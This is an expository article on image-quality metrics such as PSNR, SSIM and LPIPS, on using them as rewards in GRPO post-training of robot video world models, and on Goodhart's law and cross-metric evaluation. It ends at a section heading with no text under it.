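# Tuning a generative model on one image-quality metric and judging it on others

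## Image-quality metrics, post-training and Goodhart's law

Further training can raise an image or video generator's score on a chosen quality metric. The tuned model usually does best on that metric and less well on others. When developers tune several copies of one model, each on a different metric, each copy tends to score highest of the group on the metric it was tuned for.

This further training is called post-training, and the model before it is the base model. The reward metric is the one that post-training raises. A held-out metric measures the result but is not used to train the model or to choose the checkpoint (the saved version that the developers keep). Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison with five reward metrics in *RLVR-World* and found that the pattern generally held. Their generator was a world model, which predicts the next camera frame from earlier frames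 and a robot's actions. A recording supplies the true next frame, so a computer can measure each prediction's error.

Full-reference metrics compare an output with the true image. They suit video prediction, deblurring and compression, where a true image exists. When someone asks a generator for "a red bicycle", there is no true image, so judging the output requires other kinds of metric.

### Five metrics that need the true image

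Call the true pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the output's values $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, and mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - x_i)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. Here $L$ is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image:

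$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Suppose an image has four pixels with true values 100, 120, 140 and 160, and a model outputs 102, 118, 144 and 160. The errors are +2, −2, +4 and 0. MAE is (2 + 2 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. MSE is (4 + 4 + 16 + 0)/4 = 6, and PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025/6), or about 40.3 dB. A second output gets the first three pixels right and misses the last by 6. Its MAE is better, at 1.5, but its MSE is worse, at 9 (PSNR 38.6 dB), because squaring gives larger errors more weight.

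PSNR and MSE always rank two outputs for a single image the same way, because PSNR is a decreasing function of MSE, but their averages over many images can rank models differently. Two images with MSEs of 10 and 1,000 have PSNRs of 38.1 and 18.1 dB, which average 28.1 dB, whereas the PSNR of their average MSE is only 21.1 dB. A model that does very well on easy frames and badly on hard ones therefore looks better in average PSNR than in average MSE.

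All three metrics add up pixel errors without regard to where the errors lie or what pattern they make. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) illustrated this in *Image Quality Assessment* by damaging a photograph of a boat in five ways, each adjusted to an MSE of 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The version with stretched contrast still looked very good, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions had permanently lost detail.

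Their alternative was the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small windows of the two images in three respects: average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast are taken out. With $\mu$ for the mean of a window, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two windows, the three terms are

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

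SSIM is their product. With the usual choice of $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and pattern terms merge into one fraction:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l \cdot c \cdot s = l \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

The constants $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ keep the fractions stable in dark or flat regions. Wang and colleagues called the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that they hardly affected the results. The window is 11 pixels square, weighted towards its centre by a Gaussian of standard deviation 1.5. It slides across the image, and the image's score is the mean over all positions.

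A uniform change in brightness shows how SSIM differs from MSE. *SSIM against MSE*, an interactive teaching page, gives the example of an image in which every pixel is 40 levels too bright. The MSE is 1,600 and the PSNR is about 16 dB, which suggest a badly damaged image. In SSIM, only the brightness term changes, and the other two stay at 1. The brightness term is 0.946 for a window whose mean rises from 100 to 140, but 0.60 for a darker window whose mean rises from 20 to 60. Wang and colleagues designed it this way because the smallest brightness change people notice is roughly proportional to the brightness of the background.

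SSIM reaches 1 only when the two images are identical. It can also fall below zero, since a window whose pattern runs opposite to the true one has a negative covariance. Wang and colleagues took a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, held its MSE at 2,500, and adjusted the pixels to maximize and then minimize SSIM. The highest SSIM they reached was 0.93, with the local structure well preserved, and the lowest was −0.54, with the contrast reversed in places.

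Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) leaves pixels behind and compares the two images inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, start from a network that someone has already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG. Both images go through it. At several layers, each position in the image has a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, weights the channels, takes the squared difference between the two images, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

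$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\lVert\, w_l \odot \left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights. For the standard version, Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two damaged copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They then fitted the weights to the answers without changing the network itself.

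People do not always agree on such questions, so even a human judge would match the others only 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixelwise squared error matched people 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Three classification networks, before any fitting of weights, reached 67.0% to 68.9%. The best of them closed about half of the gap between SSIM and a human judge, but LPIPS is still an imperfect substitute for a viewer.

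| Metric | Range for 8-bit images | Better |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0 to 255 | lower |
| MSE | 0 to 65,025 | lower |
| PSNR | 0 dB upwards, infinite for a perfect match | higher |
| SSIM | above −1, up to 1 | higher |
| LPIPS | 0 upwards, with no standard maximum | lower |

Two reporting habits cause confusion. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which divides MAE by 255 and MSE by 65,025 but doesn't change PSNR. Some papers multiply scores to make them easier to read. Wu, Yin and colleagues, for example, report MSE, SSIM and LPIPS times 100, so an LPIPS of "12.2" in their results means 0.122. LPIPS values also depend on the network used to compute them, so AlexNet and VGG scores are not comparable.

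DISTS, a full-reference metric, also compares network features, but *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes it as built to tolerate a change of texture sample, such as one patch of grass in place of another. No-reference metrics, such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, estimate quality from the output alone. Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a distributional metric. It measures how far the distribution of features in a large set of outputs differs from that in a large set of real images, so it does not measure the quality of any single image.

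### The metric as a reward

A generator's main training usually optimizes something other than these scores. Wu, Yin and colleagues' base model learned to assign high probability to the recorded frames, a goal that suits large-scale training but only loosely matches how good a predicted frame looks. Post-training optimizes the score directly, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reinforcement learning as a way to shape a video model's behaviour beyond what supervised examples can do, and lists designing reliable rewards among the difficulties.

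RLVR-World uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models. One GRPO step for a model that predicts the next frame of a robot video works as follows.

1. Take a recorded clip. Give the model four past frames and the robot's actions, and keep the true next frame aside.
2. Sample a group of candidate next frames, 16 in this case. The model writes each frame as 320 tokens, which are codes for pieces of image from a list of 4,375. It draws every token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the candidates differ.
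3. Decode the tokens into pixels and score each candidate against the true frame. Where a lower score is better, as with LPIPS, flip the sign, so that a higher reward always means a better score.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the candidate's advantage.
5. Adjust the model so that the tokens of candidates with positive advantages become likelier, and those of candidates with negative advantages less likely.

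Suppose the group has four candidates with LPIPS scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. The rewards are −0.10, −0.12, −0.14 and −0.16, and their mean is −0.13. The candidates therefore lie +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.0009 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009)/4, about 0.0224. Division gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Code that divides by 3 instead of 4 inside the root gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

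Four candidates with scores of 0.1000, 0.1002, 0.1004 and 0.1006 would get exactly the same advantages as four with evenly spaced scores and much larger gaps, although no viewer could tell the first four apart. When all the scores in a group are close together, GRPO pushes as hard on a trivial difference as it would on a large one in a more varied group.

MSE and PSNR rank any group of candidates identically, but they produce different rewards even after normalisation, which removes differences in scale but leaves PSNR's logarithmic dependence on MSE. Suppose four candidates have MSEs of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Each doubling of MSE lowers PSNR by about 3 dB, so the PSNRs are evenly spaced and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With negative MSE as the reward, they are +1.03, +0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. The MSE reward therefore gives the worst candidate a larger penalty and the best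 candidate a smaller advantage than the PSNR reward does.

A reward can also combine several scores. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, averaged over the frames of a clip and then normalised within the group in the same way.

The adjustment in step 5 has a built-in brake. For candidate $i$ and token $t$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that produced the sample. Training raises the average, over tokens and candidates, of

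$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage, which every token in the candidate shares. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, say, a good candidate's token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. The clipping limits how much the model can gain from a single batch of samples. It does nothing to stop many small moves in one direction from adding up.

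The last term deals with that. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference, here the base model. It is zero when the two are identical. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe choosing its weight $\beta$ as a matter of caution, because a larger weight keeps the model closer to the reference, which is safer but may slow learning.

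The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler objective, the average raw reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The distribution that maximises it is the base model's probability for each output multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward, and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the base model finds two outputs equally likely, and their LPIPS scores are 0.10 and 0.12. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the output with the lower, better score becomes $e^1$ or 2.7 times as likely as the other. If $\beta$ is 0.005, it becomes $e^4$ or 55 times as likely. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to whichever output scores best. GRPO's normalisation changes these numbers but not the tendency.

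RLVR-World gave the penalty a weight of 0.001, which is small compared with advantages of around 1, and its runs lasted only about 200 steps, which also limits drift. The penalty measures only distance from the base model, so it restrains changes that improve the pictures as well as changes that raise the score without improving them.

An older and more direct way to tune on a metric is to use it as a loss. Ding and colleagues did this with eleven metrics, training networks for denoising, deblurring, super-resolution and compression. The network produces an image, and the metric measures its distance from the true image. Training uses calculus to work out how each pixel should change to reduce that distance, then passes this information back through the network to adjust its parameters. This works only if every step from parameters to score is differentiable, meaning smooth enough for calculus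 to apply.

A token-based generator breaks that chain, because drawing a token at random is a jump. GRPO does not need the chain because it uses only the value of the score, so it can work with any score that a computer can calculate, smooth or not. But it gets much less information this way, since the score is one number for a whole frame, while a loss gives a direction for each pixel. GRPO also learns only from candidates that the model itself produced. Wu, Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with that limit. One sample from the tuned model beat the best of five from the base model, but with 100 samples from each, the base model's best was better. On this evidence, much of the effect of post-training was to make the model more often produce good outputs that the base model could already produce occasionally.

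Wu, Yin and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", in contrast to rewards from a model trained to imitate human preferences. LPIPS is verifiable in the sense that anyone can recompute the score and get the same number. But LPIPS is itself a trained network with weights fitted to human choices, and a correctly computed score can still be an inaccurate measure of the picture.

### Goodhart's law

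The worry about tuning on any such score is older than image generators. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated it in 1975 at a conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy, because some measures of it had reliably tracked national income, and hence inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure with the steadiest record. Goodhart recalled, in a passage reproduced on the blog page *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that many of these relationships then broke down, and that the breakdown was often worst for the measure a country had picked. His original wording of the law, which he meant as a throwaway line, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

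Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces Strathern's version through an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin and considers her version more succinct and more general than the original.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses a point that the short version of the law omits, that a regularity can be real and still depend on the conditions under which someone collected the data. The agreement between LPIPS and human judgement is a regularity of this kind. Zhang and colleagues measured it before anyone had tuned a generator on LPIPS, using images altered by noise, blur and compression and the outputs of existing algorithms, some of which had been trained on a related loss.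 Their figures are sound for images like those, but do not show how well LPIPS ranks the outputs of a model tuned for hundreds of steps to lower it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider someone who cannot act on a goal directly and so selects by a proxy, a quantity that has tracked the goal so far. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection destroys the statistical link between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish four ways this can happen. In their basic model, selection keeps every state whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

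For a tuned generator, the goal, or true target, is a picture that looks right to people or a prediction that serves its user, and the proxy is the reward metric. Strathern's "target" is this proxy once someone starts to aim at it. Post-training applies the pressure, because each GRPO step shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores, which is a gradual form of the cut-off. Developers add more when they train several versions and keep the checkpoint with the best score. More steps, a weaker drift penalty and a longer search through checkpoints all increase the pressure.

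A metric can stay useful after someone starts optimising it, so the popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. Manheim and Garrabrant are concerned with optimisation that has gone so far that more of it is useless or harmful. Score and quality may rise together before that point.

Uneven scores across metrics can reflect specialisation rather than Goodhart's law. A model may score best on the metric it was tuned on, but lower than models tuned on other metrics when judged on those metrics, because it has traded some of one real quality for more of another. A metric is exploited when its score keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. The reward rises in both cases, so the training curve cannot distinguish them.

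## Testing each tuned model on every metric

A tuned model's scores are hard to interpret on their own. If a model tuned on LPIPS has a mediocre PSNR, the tuning may have reduced its pixel accuracy, or the base model may have been unable to achieve a higher PSNR however it was tuned. Tuning a second copy of the same base model on PSNR, with the same effort, shows how high a PSNR was attainable.

### One copy for each metric

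The full test extends this to every metric of interest.

1. Make one copy of the base model for each metric.
2. Tune each copy on its own metric. Keep everything else the same, including the training clips, the number of updates, the group size and the weight of the drift penalty.
3. Decide beforehand which checkpoint to keep. It can be the last one, or the one with the best reward on a set of clips reserved for this choice. Choosing by the score on the test clips would flatter each copy on its own metric.
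4. Run every copy and the base model on the same test clips, with the same sampling settings and the same number of samples per clip.
5. Score all the outputs on all the metrics. Put the averages in a table with a row for each reward and a column for each metric.
6. Repeat the tuning with new random seeds, to learn how much the scores vary between runs that differ only by chance.

The result might look like this. The numbers are invented, and bold type marks the best score in each column.

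| Reward metric | PSNR (dB), higher is better | SSIM, higher is better | LPIPS, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 0.800 | 0.130 |
| PSNR | **26.0** | 0.815 | 0.134 |
| SSIM | 25.8 | **0.820** | 0.128 |
| LPIPS | 25.3 | 0.806 | **0.110** |

The table can also include metrics that no copy was tuned on, such as DISTS. In those columns, no copy has the advantage of being scored on its own reward.

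"The same effort" in step 2 is hard to arrange. Equal numbers of updates can require different amounts of compute, because some metrics take much longer to calculate. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, a training step took about 41 seconds with a reward made of LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, and 129 seconds with HPSv3, a large network that predicts human preferences. Equal settings can also be unfair, since a learning rate that suits one metric may be too high for another. When Ding and colleagues trained networks on eleven metrics, two of the metrics (FSIM and VSI) needed a smaller learning rate and a cap on the size of each update to train stably.

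The test can take little compute. Wu and colleagues tuned their next-frame model for 200 steps in 3.5 hours on four graphics processors, or 14 processor-hours. At that rate, tuning five copies would take 70 processor-hours, and tuning all five three times would take 210. Training the base model and its tokenizer (the network that turns frames into tokens) took about 890 processor-hours.

### Why each copy wins its own column

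In the invented table the bold figures run down the diagonal. A short argument shows why real tables tend to look the same.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all models that training can reach from the base model within the budget. Let $m_j(\theta)$ be the average score of model $\theta$ on metric $j$, with the sign flipped for metrics like LPIPS so that higher is always better. Suppose that tuning on metric $j$ finds the best model in the set, and call it $\theta_j$. Then by definition

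$$m_j(\theta_j) \ge m_j(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta.$$

The copy tuned on some other metric, $\theta_i$, also belongs to $\Theta$, because it started from the same base model and had the same budget. Putting $\theta_i$ in place of $\theta$ gives

$$m_j(\theta_j) \ge m_j(\theta_i).$$

So no other copy can beat $\theta_j$ on metric $j$. The base model can't beat it either, because training may leave a model unchanged, so $\Theta$ includes the base model.

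The proof doesn't depend on what the metric measures. If the metric were the average redness of a frame, the copy tuned on it would score best in the redness column, probably by producing solid red frames, and the inequality would hold just as it does for LPIPS. A model's win on the metric it was tuned on is therefore evidence that the optimisation worked, but not that the pictures are good.

Real training stops somewhere short of the best model. If $\theta_j$ is within $\varepsilon_j$ of the best attainable score, another copy can lead it by at most that much:

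$$m_j(\theta_i) \le m_j(\theta_j) + \varepsilon_j$$

This makes the inequality a test of the training. If the SSIM-tuned copy scores 0.2 dB higher on PSNR than the PSNR-tuned copy, then tuning on PSNR fell at least 0.2 dB short of the PSNR the model could have reached.

Before blaming the optimiser, one should rule out simpler explanations. The lead may be due to chance. The losing copy may be the best on the training clips and only slightly worse on new ones. Or its reward may differ slightly from the metric in the table. For example, GRPO normalises rewards within each group of candidates, so it does not maximise exactly the average that the table reports.

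Ding and colleagues used the inequality as a check. They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of eleven metrics and four tasks. They trained each network first on MAE and then on its own metric. On images outside the training set, 43 of the 44 came first on the metric they were tuned on. If the choice of metric had made no difference, each network would have had a one in eleven chance of coming first, and only about four would have done so.

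The one failure was a deblurring network trained on MAE in both stages. It came second on MAE, behind a network that had switched to the normalised Laplacian pyramid distance (NLPD), a metric that imitates the early stages of human vision. The MAE-trained network could evidently have reduced MAE further. Ding and colleagues note that the two networks' images look alike, and they take the overall result only as confirmation that their training procedure was sound. To find out which images were better, they turned to human viewers.

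### The share of the available gain

The most informative entries in the table are off the diagonal, where each network is scored on metrics it was not tuned on, and the size of each shortfall matters there. Ding and colleagues report their scores as ranks from 1 to 11, which are enough for a pass-or-fail check but don't show how large a shortfall is. A second-place network could be behind by an invisible amount or by most of the improvement that tuning can achieve.

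Raw differences are also awkward, since a gap of 0.7 dB in PSNR and a gap of 0.02 in LPIPS have no common unit. One way round this is to ask how much of the available gain a copy captures. Write $\theta_0$ for the base model. For the copy tuned on metric $i$ and judged on metric $j$, the share is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{m_j(\theta_i) - m_j(\theta_0)}{m_j(\theta_j) - m_j(\theta_0)}$$

The denominator is the gain from tuning on metric $j$ directly, and the numerator is what the other copy gained on $j$ without aiming for it. In the invented table, tuning on PSNR raises PSNR from 25.0 to 26.0 dB. Tuning on LPIPS raises it to 25.3 dB, which is 0.3 out of 1.0, or 30% of the available gain. The full set is:

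| Reward metric | Share of PSNR gain | Share of SSIM gain | Share of LPIPS gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 100% | 75% | −20% |
| SSIM | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| LPIPS | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Among the three tuned copies, the LPIPS-tuned one ranks last on PSNR and the PSNR-tuned one ranks last on LPIPS. These ranks don't show that the LPIPS-tuned copy has a better PSNR than the base model, while the PSNR-tuned copy has a worse LPIPS. A share is low but positive when tuning on one metric slightly improved another, and negative when it made the other worse, so a negative share is a better reason to look at the pictures.

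A share above 100% is possible if the copy tuned on $j$ did not reach the best attainable score, so it is another sign of incomplete training.

Multiplying a metric by 100 doesn't change the shares, but replacing MSE with PSNR does, because the logarithm changes the relative sizes of the gaps. The shares also become erratic when the denominator is small. If tuning on SSIM raises SSIM by only 0.002, and scores vary by 0.001 from run to run, the shares in the SSIM column are mostly noise. Even a share of 100% can represent a gain too small to see, so the raw scores belong next to the shares.

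### Robot video in RLVR-World

Wu and colleagues used the RT-1 dataset, which contains 87,212 recordings of a Google robot that a person steers remotely to handle objects on a tabletop. They set aside 1% of the recordings for testing. Their base models were two transformers with 138 million parameters each, which is small for a video generator. One predicts the next frame from four past frames. The other predicts seven frames in a row, relying partly on its own earlier predictions.

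Their default reward adds the mean absolute pixel error, which they call L1, to LPIPS and flips the sign:

$$R = -\sum_{\text{frames}} \left( L_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS} \right)$$

The scores below are theirs, with MSE, SSIM and LPIPS multiplied by 100.

| Task | Model | MSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | Base | 0.336 | 25.3 | 81.7 | 13.0 |
| One frame | Tuned | 0.287 | 25.9 | 83.1 | 12.2 |
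| Seven frames | Base | 0.659 | 23.1 | 80.9 | 14.8 |
| Seven frames | Base, repeats rejected | 0.593 | 23.3 | 81.0 | 14.4 |
| Seven frames | Tuned | 0.486 | 24.1 | 82.4 | 13.4 |

Tuning with this mixed reward improved all four metrics over the base model on both tasks, including SSIM, which was not part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues also give the gains as percentages, such as 14.3% on MSE and 2.6% on PSNR for the one-frame task. The difference between those two figures means very little, because PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale. Percentages like these therefore can't show which metric a model improved on most.

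The seven-frame base model often repeated a frame when it should have predicted movement. Tuning reduced its repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. To find out how much of the tuned model's improvement came from avoiding repeats, Wu and colleagues resampled the base model until it gave a prediction without them. This filter alone achieved about 38% of the improvement in MSE, 29% of the improvement in LPIPS and 7% of the improvement in SSIM.

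They also checked whether more ordinary training would have done as well. Another 150,000 steps lowered the base model's LPIPS from 14.8 to 14.5, while a few hundred steps of tuning lowered it to 13.4.

The reported spread is tiny, for example ±0.01 on the one-frame model's LPIPS of 12.2, but it comes from sampling the same trained model three times. This shows that the test score is stable for that model, but not how much the score would differ after a second tuning run.

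To compare rewards, they tuned five more copies of the one-frame model, one each on MAE, MSE, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. They chart the scores and write that the models "generally" did best on their own metric. If every run had reached the best attainable score, the inequality would imply that each model always did best on its own metric, so "generally" leaves open the possibility that some runs fell short. Exceptions are most likely among MAE, MSE and PSNR, which all measure pixel error. Copies tuned on these three should score nearly the same, so chance can decide their order. It would be more surprising if a copy tuned on pixel error beat the LPIPS-tuned copy on LPIPS.

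### Single rewards and a combined reward

*Persistent Robot World Models* reports a numerical comparison of this kind on a longer task. The model generates five frames for each of three cameras, two beside the robot and one on its wrist. It then treats those frames as the past and generates five more, so its errors accumulate. The comparison covers ten such steps, or 50 frames per camera, and uses DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation recordings.

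The base model, Ctrl-World, is a diffusion model, which produces frames by gradually removing noise rather than by choosing tokens, so the usual form of GRPO does not apply. Like GRPO, the method used instead scores each candidate against its group, here sixteen clips that continue from the same previously generated frames. It then moves the model towards the five best clips and away from the five worst, and ignores the rest. Every run had the same number of updates.

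Four of the rows below come from this comparison, and bold marks the best score among them. The last row is a control from another experiment in the same paper. The model in that experiment also trained on its own generated past, but it learned to reproduce the compressed codes of the true frames and had no image metric as a reward.

| Reward | PSNR (dB), outside cameras | PSNR (dB), wrist | SSIM, outside cameras | SSIM, wrist | LPIPS, outside cameras | LPIPS, wrist |
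|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR only | **25.57** | **20.45** | 0.871 | 0.716 | 0.1189 | 0.3544 |
| SSIM only | 25.40 | 20.24 | **0.872** | **0.724** | 0.1178 | 0.3516 |
| LPIPS only | 25.17 | 19.90 | 0.868 | 0.708 | **0.1156** | **0.3242** |
| Combined | 25.52 | 20.40 | **0.872** | 0.721 | 0.1162 | 0.3387 |
| Control | 25.35 | 20.17 | 0.868 | 0.710 | 0.119 | 0.338 |

Each single-metric run scores best on its own metric for both kinds of camera, with one tie. The gaps are widest on the wrist camera, where the LPIPS-only run's PSNR is 0.55 dB lower than the PSNR-only run's, so its squared error on a typical frame is about 13% higher. The PSNR-only run does worse on LPIPS, with a distance from the true frames 9% greater than the LPIPS-only run's. The outside cameras show the same pattern, with smaller gaps of 0.40 dB and 3%.

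The SSIM-only run resembles the PSNR-only run more than the LPIPS-only one. Its wrist LPIPS of 0.3516 is nearly as poor as the PSNR-only run's 0.3544. Tuning on SSIM had almost no advantage over tuning on PSNR for this learned perceptual metric here, even though SSIM is often called a perceptual metric too.

The combined run comes close to the best result on every metric, but closer on some than on others. On the wrist camera, its PSNR is 0.05 dB below the best, a small gap compared with the 0.55 dB between the best and worst runs. Its LPIPS is 0.0145 worse than the best, nearly half the gap between the best and worst runs. Anyone who cares mainly about LPIPS gives up a good deal by choosing this mixture.

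The inequality also applies to the combined reward, because a weighted sum of metrics is itself a metric. The combined reward is SSIM minus LPIPS, plus PSNR/32. Calculated from the wrist-camera averages, it is 1.020 for the combined run, 1.006 for the LPIPS-only run, 1.005 for the SSIM-only run and 1.001 for the PSNR-only run. The combined run also comes first on the outside cameras, with 1.553 against 1.551 for the next best. Its good all-round results are therefore the same effect as the LPIPS-only run's win on LPIPS, since both runs did best on the quantity they were tuned for.

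### Are the gaps larger than chance?

The comparison gives one result for each reward and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. The paper also varies several other training settings while keeping the combined reward, and those runs give a rough idea of how much scores can differ. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst run in each set.

| What differed between runs | PSNR, outside (dB) | LPIPS, outside | PSNR, wrist (dB) | LPIPS, wrist |
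|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward (4 runs) | 0.40 | 0.0033 | 0.55 | 0.0302 |
| Group size and number of candidates kept (5 runs) | 0.27 | 0.0069 | 0.29 | 0.0259 |
| Length of the generated past in training (5 runs) | 0.12 | 0.0013 | 0.18 | 0.0042 |

The choice of reward affected PSNR more than group size or filtering did. It affected LPIPS about as much as they did on the wrist camera, and only half as much on the outside cameras. Tripling the learning rate lowered PSNR by 0.50 dB and worsened LPIPS by 0.007 on the outside cameras, which was more than any change of reward did.

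The PSNR-only run scores 0.55 dB better on PSNR than the LPIPS-only run but 0.030 worse on LPIPS. These large differences in opposite directions support a real trade-off between the two rewards. Luck is a poor explanation for them, because a run that simply went better than another should score better on every metric, as mostly happens with the other settings.

The small gaps are much less reliable. In a test of how quickly the reference model should follow the model in training, two runs differed by 0.06 dB on the wrist camera, and the paper describes that test's differences as "within measurement noise". By that standard, the 0.05 dB gap between the PSNR-only and combined runs is no evidence that tuning on PSNR alone gives a better PSNR than combined tuning.

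Repeated runs would settle such cases. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and each reward has $n$ runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For illustration, if $s$ were 0.1 dB, three runs per reward would give a standard error of 0.08 dB. A gap of 0.55 dB would then be well above the noise, but a gap of 0.05 dB would be too small to detect.

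One of the runs with other settings is directly relevant to the inequality because it beat each single-metric run on the metric that run was tuned on, for both the wrist and outside cameras. It used the combined reward but kept only the two best and two worst candidates from each group. Its wrist-camera scores were 0.727 for SSIM, 20.69 dB for PSNR and 0.3212 for LPIPS, and it did similarly well on the outside cameras.

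This is consistent with the proof, which compares models with the same training settings. But it shows that none of the single-metric runs came near the limit of what the base model could reach. An LPIPS-only run that kept two and two might do better still, and these figures don't show whether the gap between rewards would then grow or shrink.

### The missing base model

The reward comparison has no row for the base model, so the shares are impossible to calculate. The missing row matters a great deal. The LPIPS-only run reached 19.90 dB on the wrist camera and the PSNR-only run 20.45 dB. If the base model scored 18.90 dB, LPIPS tuning captured 65% of the available gain. If the base model scored 19.70 dB, the share is 27%. At 20.00 dB it is −22%, and LPIPS tuning made the PSNR worse. (All three base scores are hypothetical.)

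The base model's scores in the paper's main results cover only fourteen steps. Over the longer stretch, the tuned model's wrist PSNR is lower than over fourteen steps, as expected, at 19.39 dB, but its LPIPS is better, at 0.277 against 0.339. Longer predictions should not be closer to the truth, so the two LPIPS figures were probably calculated differently, and a share that mixed them would be meaningless.

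The control is the closest substitute for a base row, and its scores do cover ten steps. It is imperfect because it is also a trained model and may not have had the same number of updates. On the wrist camera, the LPIPS-only run has a lower PSNR than the control (19.90 against 20.17 dB), and the PSNR-only and SSIM-only runs have a worse LPIPS (0.354 and 0.352 against 0.338). Each run therefore did worse than the control, which had no image metric as its reward, on at least one metric that the run was not tuned on. But the PSNR-only run beat the control on SSIM, and the SSIM-only run beat it on PSNR.

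They may still have beaten the base model. The paper does give base scores for ten steps on two other robot datasets, where the combined reward raised PSNR by 1.2 and 2.8 dB. If the gain on DROID was close to that, the LPIPS-only run, which scored half a decibel below the combined one, was still above the base model on PSNR. This is a guess from other data, and scoring the untuned model on the same clips would have settled the question without any extra training.

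### Two readings of the same pattern

Wu and colleagues present their five copies as a further demonstration that optimising a metric directly works. The table supports this claim about the training method, because the copy tuned on each metric scores best on it. A reward of one number per frame could easily have been too weak a signal to move the chosen metric more than the others.

*Persistent Robot World Models* gives the same pattern as a reason to combine rewards. According to the paper, each model tuned on a single metric scores best on that metric and does worse on others. The paper calls the combined reward "a necessary regularizer", meaning that it stops the model from sacrificing overall quality to improve one score.

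The two readings are compatible, but the second assumes that all three metrics matter. A user who cared only about LPIPS would prefer the LPIPS-only run, despite its low PSNR. If all three metrics matter, the combined run is the natural choice and its win is unsurprising. "Necessary" is too strong on this evidence. The comparison uses only the three metrics that make up the combined reward, and the paper's human raters compared the combined-reward model only with the base model, never with a single-metric one. Scoring the models on a metric outside all four rewards would have been a fairer test of whether the mixture protects quality in general or only the scores it contains.

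## Why the best output under one metric is not the best under another

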